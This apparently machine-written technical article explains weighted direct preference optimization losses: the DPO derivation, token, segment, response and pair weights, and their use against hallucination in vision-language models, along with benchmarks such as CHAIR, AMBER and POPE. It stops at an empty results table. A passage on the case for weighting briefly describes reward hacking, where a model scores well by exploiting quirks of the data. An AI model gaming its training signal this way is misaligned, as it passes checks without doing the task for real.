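# Weighted DPO losses: emphasising particular segments or preference pairs, and when it helps

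## How DPO learns from a pair of responses

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example has a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response a human annotator or another model preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. DPO compares whole responses, so if one wrong phrase made a response worse, the training loss gives that phrase no more weight than the correct words around it.

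Weighted DPO losses give extra weight to particular tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time), marked phrases, or particular preference pairs. Much of the work on them grew out of attempts to stop image-describing models from mentioning things that are not in the image.

### From a reward to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. Before DPO, developers usually trained a separate reward model to score chosen responses above rejected ones, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring text. DPO pursues the same objective without the separate reward model. It needs two models in memory at once, compared with four for the earlier procedure, as Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*.

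The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into the outcomes of comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of an annotator preferring y_w depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

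The aim of training is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this training. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference. Without the penalty, the model could drift into text on which the reward is inaccurate, or collapse onto a few high-reward answers. The problem has a known exact solution:

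π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In this formula π and π_ref are the probabilities that the optimal model and the reference model give to a response. Z(x), the partition function, is a sum over every possible response, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute that sum in practice. Solving for the reward, however, gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

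and the troublesome term now depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains contains only quantities that a computer can read off the two models:

Δ = log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

loss = −log σ(βΔ)

The preference gap Δ is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's. Each log-ratio is the log-probability of the response under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model. At the start of training the two models are identical, so Δ is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. With a smaller β, reaching the same loss takes a wider gap, so the model moves further from the reference.

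### The gap as a sum over tokens

A language model gives a probability to each token in light of the prompt and all earlier tokens. The probability of a response is the product of these, and its log-probability is their sum. The preference gap is therefore a sum too:

Δ = Σ q_i (over the tokens of y_w) − Σ q_j (over the tokens of y_l)

where q is the log-ratio of a single token. Every q enters with a coefficient of 1. This is all that "DPO treats all tokens equally" means. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, make the point by writing a general weighted sum and showing plain DPO as the case where each token weight is 1.

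In an invented pair, the chosen response is "A black dog lies on a grey sofa" and the rejected one is "A black dog lies on a red sofa". The first six words are the same and have the same context, so their log-ratios are identical and cancel. Suppose that after some training "grey" has a log-ratio of +0.8 and "red" has one of −0.6. The word "sofa" follows different text in the two responses, so its log-ratios can differ. Suppose they are +0.1 in the chosen response and 0 in the rejected one. Then Δ = 0.9 − (−0.6) = 1.5, and with β = 0.1 the loss is 0.62. If the two descriptions had been written independently, they would have little or no shared opening to cancel, so nearly every word of both would contribute to Δ.

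Tokens with equal coefficients can still contribute different amounts. A token's log-ratio can rise to at most about 0.01 if the reference model gives it a probability of 99%, but to about 3.0 if the reference model gives it 5%. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) rederive DPO with each token as a separate decision, and prove that the token log-ratios can represent any pattern of per-token rewards, up to changes that leave the best policy the same. They conclude that DPO already does "some type of credit assignment", meaning that training can pick out which tokens earned the preference even though the label covers the whole response.

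Because every token has a weight of 1, a response's total weight equals its length. Li and colleagues report that chosen responses are longer than rejected ones in most pairs, so a model can widen the gap by learning to write more rather than better.

### What one training step does

The gradient of the loss shows how a single pair changes the model:

gradient = −βσ(−βΔ) · [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

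A training step moves against the gradient, so the bracket raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor βσ(−βΔ) sets the size of the step. With β = 0.1, the factor is 0.050 at the start of training, when Δ = 0. It drops to 0.012 for a pair that the model already separates well (Δ = 20) and rises to 0.088 for a pair that it orders wrongly (Δ = −20).

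So plain DPO already weights preference pairs, giving more weight to pairs it gets wrong and less to pairs it separates well. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, the language model could degenerate. But the weight is a single number for the whole pair, so it multiplies the gradient of every token in both responses equally, whether the token is part of the decisive phrase or filler. The loss also depends only on the difference between the responses, so it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less probable, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

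### Why image descriptions go wrong in a few places

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. A vision encoder turns an image into numerical features, and a connecting network converts those features into a form the language model can process. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual training recipe. Developers first train the encoder and the language model separately, on images and on text. They then align the two on images with captions and fine-tune the result on instructions about images. The finished model writes one token at a time, influenced by both the image and the words it has already written.

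Those earlier words can cause hallucination, which is content that the image does not support. Hallucinated content tends to be plausible. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a caption that adds a fork to a plate of broccoli. A model that saw only the text predicted "fork" as the most likely next word, but a model that saw only the image did not rank it among the most likely objects. In tests of four vision-language models, Li and colleagues found that about half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most common objects in COCO, a public photograph collection with labels for 80 types of object.

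This tendency has more chances to cause errors in long descriptions. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tested whether length itself causes hallucinations. They cropped images to about a third of their area, or put two sentences of description into the prompt and asked for further details. In both cases, hallucinations appeared earlier in the response. They interpret this to mean that once a model has described what it recognises, it continues with whatever fits the text so far. They tested models from 2023, but the link between length and error persists in newer ones. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of chest X-ray interpretation, found that hallucinated responses were longer than clean ones for every model it tested. The gap was widest for Gemini 3 Flash, whose hallucinated responses were 4.9 times as long.

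Studies agree less on where in the description the errors fall. In captions by the open model LLaVA-1.5, *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) reports that 4.12% of the objects mentioned in the first claim were hallucinated, compared with 17.92% from the fourth claim on. Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *HalDec-Bench*, a collection of human-checked captions from many models. Error rates were lowest in the first sentence, peaked in the second to fourth, and fell again after the sixth, where models tend to write general closing remarks.

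In the same collection, the wrong part of a description is usually small. Annotators judged 85% of sentences from ten captioning models fully correct. The share of wrong sentences ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 26.6% for ShareGPT, the weakest model. Even a low error rate per sentence puts errors in many descriptions. GPT-5 wrote 4.5 sentences per image on average, so if errors fell independently, about a quarter of its descriptions would contain at least one. On the same assumption, so would over 90% of ShareGPT's, which averaged 8.8 sentences. Within a wrong sentence, the error is often a single colour, count or position.

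Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) measured the same thing in *RLHF-V*, an early and influential weighted method, by asking annotators to correct only the hallucinated segments of model responses. The corrected responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments.

### The argument for weighting

Put next to the token sum, these figures suggest a mismatch between what DPO counts and what annotators object to. The case for weighting that Yu and colleagues and later researchers make runs as follows:

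1. DPO scores a response by adding up the log-ratios of all its tokens, each with a weight of 1.
2. In a typical flawed description most tokens are correct, and the errors sit in a few phrases.
3. Those few phrases are the reason for the preference.
4. Most of the terms in the sum therefore concern text that did not decide the preference. Training on them spends effort on accidents of wording, or teaches habits that merely happen to go with the label.
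5. A larger weight on the decisive phrases raises their share of the preference gap and of the gradient, so that the model learns more about the error from the same number of pairs.

Yu and colleagues support the fourth step by dividing the difference between a chosen and a rejected response into three components: the behaviour that people truly prefer, shallow features that correlate with the label but have nothing to do with human judgement, and random variation in phrasing. Fitting the shallow features leads to reward hacking, where a model scores well by exploiting a quirk of the data. The variation in phrasing does not bias training, but it means the model needs more examples.

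The argument also applies to text. Xiao and colleagues observe that when a long chain of reasoning contains one mistake, DPO penalises the entire output, including the correct steps. Li and colleagues argue the same for ordinary chat responses, where words with little relevance to the question can dominate the sum.

The token sum follows from algebra, and the counts of correct sentences are measurements. When an annotator has edited only a few phrases, those phrases explain the preference almost by construction, but this is much less certain when the two responses are independent attempts. Whether weighting such phrases more heavily produces a better model has to be tested against plain DPO on the same data.

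### How researchers measure the result

Those comparisons rely on a handful of benchmarks, each blind to something. The oldest measure of hallucination is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), from Rohrbach and colleagues. It extracts the objects that a caption mentions, maps synonyms to COCO's 80 object types, checks them against the annotations, and reports two rates:

object level = hallucinated object mentions / all object mentions

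response level = responses with at least one hallucinated object / all responses

Object HalBench, the most common form of CHAIR in work on weighted DPO, tests detailed descriptions. Yu and colleagues ran it with eight prompts to make the results more stable. In their tests, 22.6% of the objects LLaVA-1.5 mentioned were hallucinated, and 46.3% of its responses contained at least one hallucinated object, so the two rates can differ widely. Lower is better for both.

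CHAIR cannot detect a wrong colour, count or position, or any object outside the 80 types, so it misses many errors. Only 41.2% of the corrections in the data of Yu and colleagues concerned objects, and in *HalDec-Bench* attributes such as colour and texture were the most common type of error for many models. CHAIR scores also depend on length and phrasing. When Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", its object-level rate rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. CHAIR does not reward mentioning what is there, so a model can improve its score by describing less.

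AMBER addresses that last weakness. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, collected 1,004 images, annotated the visible objects in each, and asked models to "Describe this image." Their hallucination rate is the share of responses with at least one hallucinated object. Alongside it they report coverage:

coverage = annotated objects that the response mentions / all annotated objects in the image

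A fall in the hallucination rate is good evidence of better grounding only if coverage doesn't fall too. In the original tests, GPT-4V had a higher hallucination rate than Qwen-VL (30.7% against 23.6%), but it also covered more of the objects (67.1% against 49.4%). AMBER also misses some hallucinations, because it discards every noun that is not on its master list of annotated objects.

Human judges can catch errors of any type, but their evaluations use smaller samples. In Yu and colleagues' MHumanEval, annotators mark the hallucinated segments in 146 responses, so a single response can change the overall hallucination rate by 0.7 percentage points.

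POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), by Li, Du and colleagues, tests a model with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" instead of having it describe the image. The standard version uses 500 COCO images with six questions each, and the correct answer to half the questions is "yes". The questions about absent objects come in three sets, covering random objects, common objects, and objects that often appear alongside those in the image. The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects it confirms). A model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 66.7, so a model scoring in the sixties may not be distinguishing present objects from absent ones.

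POPE takes its answers from COCO, and many are wrong. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, rechecked the labels and found errors in 9.3% of the "yes" answers and 1.7% of the "no" answers. Another 13.8% and 4.3%, respectively, were ambiguous. With the corrected labels, the model that had the best average F1 fell to tenth of 17. The effect is strongest for good models, whose remaining "errors" are mostly labelling mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026), which proposes a faster way of running image-reasoning agents, counted 234 wrong answers in one part of its system. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these were right and 41 were removed as ambiguous. Gains of about a point on the original POPE are therefore weak evidence that a model has improved.

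Researchers disagree about whether a model's yes/no answers reveal anything about its free descriptions. Yu and colleagues left yes/no tests out of their hallucination measures because they think these tests do not reflect how models behave in long responses. Li and colleagues report that the answers and descriptions agree closely, at least for two early models. InstructBLIP answered "no" when asked about 1,303 objects, and none of them appeared in its captions. However, those captions were very short, and the disagreement is about long ones.

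The last group of benchmarks tests whether a model still performs well on tasks that the preference data did not target. GQA's questions about photographs combine several objects and relations. SEED-Bench has multiple-choice questions on many kinds of visual understanding. MME consists mostly of yes/no questions on perception and reasoning; its hallucination subset, as *Generate, but Verify* (2025) describes it, covers the existence, number, position and colour of objects. Researchers need these tests because less hallucination does not always come with better general ability. On GQA images, MiniGPT-4 scored slightly above LLaVA on POPE (67.1 against 66.6) but answered fewer of the GQA questions correctly (42.2% against 47.6%). All three benchmarks mark short answers, so a stable score does not show whether the model's longer writing has become less detailed or more repetitive.

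## Where a weight can enter the loss

The argument for weighting does not determine where in the loss to put the extra weight. Researchers use "weighting" for at least five different changes to the loss, and two methods meant to weight severe errors more heavily can move a model in different directions.

Let ℓ_w and ℓ_l be the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, so that Δ = ℓ_w − ℓ_l. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, and g_i or g_j the gradient of a single token's log-probability. The reference model is frozen, so it contributes nothing to these gradients. The formulas treat each weight as a constant within a training step.

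| Change | Loss for one pair | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain DPO) | −log σ(βΔ) | −βσ(−βΔ) · [g_w − g_l] |
| Token weights a | −log σ(βΔ_a), with Δ_a = Σ a_i q_i − Σ a_j q_j | −βσ(−βΔ_a) · [Σ a_i g_i − Σ a_j g_j] |
| Weight S on the rejected response | −log σ(β(ℓ_w − Sℓ_l)) | −βσ(−β(ℓ_w − Sℓ_l)) · [g_w − S g_l] |
| A separate β_p for each pair | −log σ(β_pΔ) | −β_pσ(−β_pΔ) · [g_w − g_l] |
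| Factor c outside the logarithm | −c log σ(βΔ) | −cβσ(−βΔ) · [g_w − g_l] |
| Margin m | −log σ(βΔ − m) | −βσ(m − βΔ) · [g_w − g_l] |

The bottom three changes leave the bracket as it is in plain DPO, so they alter how far a pair moves the model but not in which direction. Token weights and a weight on one response change the bracket.

### Weights on tokens

A segment weight is a token weight shared by every token in a marked phrase. Yu and colleagues' loss, dense direct preference optimization (DDPO), gives corrected segments a weight above 1.

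If a chosen response has 64 tokens and 8 of them belong to corrected phrases, those 8 tokens hold 8/64 = 12.5% of the response's total weight in plain DPO. Giving each corrected token a weight of 5 raises their combined weight to 40, while the other 56 tokens keep a combined weight of 56, so the corrected share rises to 40/96, about 42%. Dividing every weight by the total of 96 makes the weights sum to 1. Each corrected token then has a weight of 0.052 and each unchanged token has a weight of 0.010.

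The division leaves the 42% unchanged but shrinks the preference gap. In plain DPO this response's weights sum to 64, so a loss whose weights sum to 1 needs a much larger β to have a comparable effect. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) normally make the weights sum to the response's length. When they tried weights that sum to 1, they raised β from 0.005 to 2.0. Values of β are therefore not comparable between losses that are normalised differently. If the weights in the example still summed to 64, each corrected token would have a weight of 3.33 and each unchanged token 0.67, a third less than in plain DPO.

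A token's share of the gradient also differs from its share of the weight, because the gradient depends on the token's probability. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) calculates the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. The absolute values of this gradient sum to 2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, so the gradient is close to zero for a token the model already predicts with high probability. Suppose the model gives each corrected token a probability of 0.2 and each unchanged token 0.95. The sums are then 1.6 and 0.1 per token, and the corrected tokens account for 70% of the total in plain DPO and 92% with a segment weight of 5. So when the model gives the corrected tokens a low probability, plain DPO may already concentrate on them, and the weight adds less than the increase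 in their share of the weight from 12.5% to 42% suggests. The weight matters more when the model gives the corrected tokens about the same probability as the rest.

Normalising can also disturb text that the two responses share. Let P be the sum of the log-ratios for all tokens before the first difference. In plain DPO, P cancels from both the gap and the gradient. If the chosen response's weights are divided by N_w and the rejected response's by N_l, what remains is

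P · (1/N_w − 1/N_l)

This is zero only when the two normalisers are equal. Suppose the rejected version of the 64-token response has 5 marked tokens where the chosen one has 8. Its total weight is 56 + 25 = 81, so each token in the shared opening has a net weight of 1/96 − 1/81 = −0.0019, and training lowers the opening's probability. Over an opening of 20 tokens, these net weights add up to about three quarters of the weight on one corrected token. If the rejected version had more marked tokens than the chosen one, training would raise the probability of the opening instead, and neither change would reflect an annotator's preference.

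Li and colleagues show that several length corrections are also token weights. These corrections differ in whether an opening shared by both responses still cancels. SimPO, which drops the reference model, weights each token by one over the response's length, so the opening does not cancel when the lengths differ. SamPO keeps a random sample of the longer response's tokens, which can drop part of the opening from that response only. LDDPO reduces the weight only of tokens beyond the length of the shorter response, so the opening still cancels. Li and colleagues' method gives the two responses equal total weight, which does not guarantee that the opening cancels, because each shared token must have the same weight in both responses.

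### A weight on one response

Some methods multiply only the rejected response's log-ratio by a weight. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) introduced HSA-DPO, which applies a severity score to DPO's implicit reward. In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) say that HSA-DPO's released training code weights only the rejected response. DPO-Shift, by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a number slightly below 1. Dutulescu and colleagues give each rejected token its own weight between 0 and 1.

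With S = 3, the training step pushes the rejected response down three times as strongly as it pushes the chosen response up. Weighting the whole pair by putting a factor of 3 outside the logarithm instead triples both pushes.

The shared opening now has a net coefficient of 1 − S. With S = 3, this is −2, so training pushes down every word of a correct opening two thirds as strongly as it pushes down the error. With S = 0.95, the coefficient is +0.05, so training pushes the opening up slightly.

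A larger S does not always push the rejected response down harder, because S also appears inside the logistic function. Suppose β = 0.1 and the chosen response's probability has not changed. At the start of training, S = 3 triples the push on the rejected response, but the weighted gap also grows three times as fast, so the loss flattens sooner. Once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by about 6.9, the push is the same as in plain DPO, and after that it is weaker. A large severity weight therefore makes the correction happen earlier in training, but may not make it larger in the end.

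The weight's effect on the chosen response depends on how similar the two responses are. Yang and colleagues prove that after one step, the difference between DPO-Shift and DPO in the chosen response's log-probability is proportional to (1 − S) times the inner product of g_w and g_l. When the inner product is positive, lowering the probability of one response also lowers the other's. They measured a positive value for 71.4% of test pairs from UltraFeedback, a public set of AI-scored responses, using a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. For such pairs, a weight below 1 reduces likelihood displacement of the chosen response. It usually also shrinks the preference gap, as their second measurement indicates for 81.7% of pairs. The same formula implies that a severity weight above 1 makes displacement worse for most pairs like these.

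A related method, RC-DPO, leaves the loss value unchanged and alters only the backward pass, which computes the gradients. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026), it multiplies the chosen response's gradient by α and the rejected response's by 1/α. This changes the balance between the two responses without the early flattening that S causes. But unless α is 1, no single loss function has the resulting gradient, so the DPO loss no longer directly measures what the training optimises.

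### Three ways to change a pair's influence

Doubling β looks like doubling a pair's weight, and at the start of training it is. Compare a pair with β = 0.2 to one with β = 0.4. At Δ = 0 the step factors are 0.1 and 0.2. They become equal when

0.2 / (1 + e^(0.2Δ)) = 0.4 / (1 + e^(0.4Δ))

With u = e^(0.2Δ), this reduces to u² − 2u − 1 = 0. Its positive solution, u = 1 + √2, gives Δ ≈ 4.4. Beyond that gap, the pair with the larger β has the smaller gradient.

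The next table compares this with a factor of 2 outside the logarithm and a margin of 1, both with β = 0.2. Each entry is the number that multiplies the bracket.

| Preference gap Δ | β = 0.2 | β = 0.4 | Factor of 2 | Margin of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | 0.176 | 0.393 | 0.352 | 0.191 |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.146 |
| 4.4 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.117 | 0.106 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.007 | 0.048 | 0.054 |
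| 20 | 0.0036 | 0.0001 | 0.0072 | 0.0095 |

A larger β concentrates training on pairs the model still gets wrong, and their influence fades soon after it gets them right. The outside factor keeps the ratio at exactly 2 throughout. A margin does almost nothing for a badly misordered pair, whose gradient is already near its maximum, but it keeps training on pairs after plain DPO would have mostly stopped. The margin's multiplier approaches e^m, or 2.7 for a margin of 1, as the gap widens. Only the outside factor unconditionally gives important pairs more influence for the whole of training.

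β also sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so changing it has a second effect. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, note that a large β can limit improvement and a small one can let the model degrade. *ξ-DPO* (2026) treats β's sensitivity as a defect in its own right, since small changes can alter the gradient substantially. A method that assigns a larger β to its most informative pairs therefore asks the model to stay closer to the reference on exactly those prompts. DA-DPO, which varies β with the difficulty of a pair, has to be read with this in mind.

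The outside factor has the simplest gradient, but it matters where the factor comes from. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) weights each pair by how likely the current model is to produce its two responses. This is meant to imitate drawing two responses from the current model, keeping them if the dataset contains that pair, and running DPO on what remains. Each pair would then appear in proportion to the product of its two probabilities. That product is tiny for long responses, since a response of 64 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of only about 6 in 10 million. *WPO* therefore uses a per-token average. It also blocks gradients from flowing through the weight, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by making both responses improbable.

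Margins usually express how much better the chosen response is. ODPO, from *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024), uses an increasing function of the difference between the two responses' scores. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the loss with this amount outside the multiplication by β. Alqahtani and colleagues put theirs inside:

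loss = −log σ(β[Δ − λS̄])

where S̄ is the severity of the rejected response's errors on a scale from 0 to 1. The placement makes a large difference. With their settings of λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the most severe errors have a margin of only 0.05 after the multiplication. That increases the pair's gradient by 2.5% at the start of training and can never increase it by more than 5.2%. The same 0.5 outside β would give a 24% increase at the start. It is hard to see how the margin as implemented could account for much of any difference from plain DPO.

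Changing the reference model can also add a margin. Pan and colleagues first train a model with DPO or SimPO, then start again from the original model and use the trained one as the reference. They describe the new reference as a way to reweight the data. Algebraically, it subtracts from Δ the gap that the trained model reached on the same pair, so each pair has its own margin, which is large where the first run separated the responses well.

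### What remains of the derivation

The partition function Z(x) provides a quick test of whether a weighted loss still follows from DPO's original aim of maximising a reward under a KL penalty. In plain DPO, the β log Z(x) terms in the two rewards cancel. If the rejected reward has a weight of S, subtraction gives

r(x, y_w) − S · r(x, y_l) = βℓ_w − Sβℓ_l + (1 − S)β log Z(x)

The last term vanishes only if S = 1 or log Z(x) = 0. Yang and colleagues include log Z(x) in their definition of the reward and describe their method as a coefficient on the rejected reward, but their final loss omits the last term. The loss is still usable, but it does not follow from the substitution.

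The missing term can be large. Suppose the reference model gives an answer with reward 1 in 10% of cases and an answer with reward 0 otherwise. With β = 0.1, β log Z(x) is 0.77. The missing term is then 0.04 for a weight of 0.95, which is small beside the reward difference of 1, but −1.54 for a weight of 3.

Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither an annotator's choices nor r_w − r_l, but it lowers r_w − 3r_l by 20. A weight on one reward therefore has no meaning until we fix the zero of the reward scale. Leaving out log Z(x) sets the zero at a response that has the same probability under the optimal model and the reference model. That is a possible convention, but it depends on β and the reference model, and human preferences give no reason to choose it over another.

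The changes at the level of the pair do better on this test:

- **A β for each pair** passes if it depends only on the prompt, since β_p log Z(x) is then the same for both responses. Two pairs with the same prompt and different values of β imply two different KL penalties for one problem.
- **An outside factor** does not touch the reward at all. If it depends on the two responses but not on which one won, then with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best fit is the same as for plain DPO. Zhou and colleagues' product of probabilities meets this condition. A factor based on the annotator's verdict generally does not.
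- **A margin** leaves the cancellation intact but changes what the model fits. If annotators prefer one response 75% of the time, plain DPO fits a reward difference of 1.10. With a fixed margin of 1 for whichever response wins, the best fit is 1.78, which corresponds to a preference of 86%.

Token weights are the hardest case, and Huang and colleagues make the most direct attempt to derive them. They start from a modified aim: maximise the reward minus a KL-like penalty in which each token's log-ratio has its own weight. The weights in a response average 1, so the total penalty is on the same scale as DPO's. They then define a weighted log-probability for a whole response,

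log π̃(y|x) = Σ a_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

where a_t is the weight of token t and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. They define π̃_ref in the same way for the reference model. With these in place of the ordinary probabilities, they follow the DPO derivation and arrive at

π̃*(y|x) = π̃_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Solving for the reward gives β times a weighted sum of token log-ratios, plus β log Z(x). The last term cancels as in plain DPO, and the token-weighted loss follows.

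The weak point is that π̃ need not be a probability distribution. For example, a vocabulary of two words gives four possible two-token responses. If the first token's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the second token's are 0.5 and 0.5, and the tokens' weights are 1.5 and 0.5 respectively, the four values of π̃ sum to 1.25. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and show that dividing π̃ by this sum would fix the problem without changing the loss, because the sum depends only on the prompt.

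That repair leaves a second problem. The original derivation ends with a KL divergence between the trained model and the ideal one, which is smallest when the two match, so the ideal model is the exact solution. In the weighted version, the responses still come from the ordinary model π, but the logarithm contains the weighted π̃. The expression is therefore not a KL divergence, and matching π̃* may not be optimal. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem too, calling their solution near-optimal and the true optimum intractable.

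They support "near" with a bound on the total variation distance between the two solutions, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If no token weight differs from 1 by more than δ, and no token's log-ratio exceeds C in size, the distance is at most of order √δ, but the constants can make the bound uninformative. In the 64-token example with weights of 3.33 and 0.67, δ is 2.33. Even if C is only 0.1 and responses average 64 tokens, the bound is 7.7, though the distance can never exceed 1. To bring the bound below 1, all the weights would have to lie between about 0.96 and 1.04. Huang and colleagues' own weights, taken from the model's attention, vary much more. In one dataset, where chosen responses average 269 tokens, the largest weight in a response averages 0.124 of the total, roughly 33 times an equal share.

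This is because Huang and colleagues derive the bound by showing that each of the two solutions is close to plain DPO's, and therefore that they are close to each other. So the guarantee is useful only when the weights have too little effect to be worth using. The proof also assumes that the underlying model's probabilities sum to 1, whereas the formula for π̃* makes the weighted values sum to 1, and in general a single Z(x) cannot do both. This does not harm the loss, because any term that depends only on the prompt cancels. Dutulescu and colleagues claim less for their weighted loss. They call it a "contrastive surrogate" and justify it by its gradient, which scales each rejected token's contribution by its weight.

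Researchers disagree about whether a large token weight holds the model closer to the reference or lets it move further away. Huang and colleagues say it holds the model closer, because the weight multiplies that token's KL penalty. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, define a token's credit as β/β_t, where β_t is the penalty at that position, so more credit means a looser penalty. The algebra supports Huang and colleagues. In Zhao and colleagues' own reward formula, β_t multiplies the token's log-ratio, so substituting the formula into the loss would give a token with a looser penalty a smaller coefficient, but their loss gives it a larger one. Their intuition has some basis in the training dynamics, since a weight of 5 makes a token's gradient five times larger, relative to its neighbours' gradients, than it would be in plain DPO. The stricter penalty describes where the model should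 end up for a given reward, not which tokens move first.

Starting from a separate reward and penalty for each token does not restore the exact cancellation, because each position then has its own partition function, which depends on all the earlier text. Zhao and colleagues point out that these functions generally differ once the responses have diverged, and treat their loss as an approximation. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the leftover term instead. When it compares the tokens at one position in the two responses, it corrects for the ratio of the two partition functions, which it estimates with a small added network.

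This correction requires a comparison at each position, so Nguyen and colleagues assume that a preference for one whole response is also a preference for its next token at every step. That is reasonable at the first difference between a response and its corrected version, but harder to justify for two descriptions written independently, because the twelfth token of one has no particular relation to the twelfth token of the other.

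## Weighting the corrected segments

If an annotator has marked the wrong words in a response, the loss can give those words more weight without guesswork about where the training signal belongs. Marked errors are therefore the cleanest test of the argument for weighting. The methods that use them differ mainly in whether they give the unmarked words a lower weight or remove them from the loss.

### Marked spans without pairs

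An early version did without preference pairs. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, collected 16,000 image descriptions from the model InstructBLIP, four for each of 4,000 COCO images. Annotators divided the descriptions into accurate spans, inaccurate spans and "analysis", meaning interpretation such as a remark about the mood of a scene. Fine-grained DPO (FDPO) gives each span its own loss:

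accurate span: loss = −log σ(βr)

inaccurate span: loss = −log σ(−βr)

Here r is the span's log-ratio, given the prompt and all the text before it. Training raises the probability of accurate spans, lowers that of inaccurate ones and ignores the rest.

FDPO gives each span its own step factor, whereas plain DPO has one for the whole pair. An error the model has already unlearned therefore stops contributing, while other errors in the same description still contribute. But FDPO has no second response to the same prompt, so the partition function no longer cancels, and FDPO simply leaves it out.

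FDPO also has no correct version of the error to learn from, as Yu and colleagues point out. Lowering the probability of "red" in "a red sofa" moves probability to every other word that could stand there, without specifically favouring the correct word, "grey".

When annotators then checked descriptions of 50 new images, the truthful share of the descriptive content had risen from 71% to 83%. Gunjal and colleagues also trained a reward model on the same annotations and used it to pick the best of 64 descriptions. This did slightly better, at 87%, but required generating 64 descriptions for each image. They did not compare FDPO with plain DPO, and they noticed that descriptions had become slightly more generic.

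Penalising the wrong segments can backfire. When one of their variants treated analysis spans as errors, the truthful share was 70%, no better than before training. With more random sampling it fell to 58%, compared with 75% for the version that ignored analysis. They suspect this happened because InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis. Making that sentence less likely also makes the ending less likely, so the model keeps writing after it has run out of accurate things to describe.

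### A weight of five on human corrections

Yu and colleagues had annotators rewrite the wrong segments. Each flawed response becomes the rejected one, and its corrected version, otherwise identical, becomes the chosen one. The roughly 1,400 prompts came from an existing instruction dataset and from description requests written by GPT-4. The responses came from Muffin, a vision-language model built on a language model with 13 billion parameters. Annotators corrected an average of 2.65 segments per response, or about 3,700 in total. Corrections to objects were the most common, followed by positions (20.3%), numbers (16.5%) and attributes (10.0%).

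Their loss, DDPO, replaces the log-probability of a response with a weighted average over its tokens:

(1/N) · [Σ log p (unchanged tokens) + γ Σ log p (corrected tokens)]

N = number of unchanged tokens + γ · number of corrected tokens

They set γ, the segment weight, to 5 and β to 0.5. The rest is the ordinary DPO loss.

Dividing by N keeps DDPO training on pairs that plain DPO would have mostly finished with, and this has nothing to do with which tokens carry the weight. In the earlier 64-token example, with 8 corrected tokens in each response, suppose training raises the log-probability of each corrected token by 2 in the chosen response and lowers it by 2 in the rejected one. The step factor is then still 61% of its starting value under DDPO, but only 8% under plain DPO with β = 0.1.

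Yu and colleagues tested the loss itself in one experiment. They had first fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a set of short questions about images with human answers, so their results separate the effects of this fine-tuning, the corrections and the weight. The table gives their percentages as numbers of responses out of the 146 in MHumanEval.

| Training | Any hallucination | Object | Position | Number |
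| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
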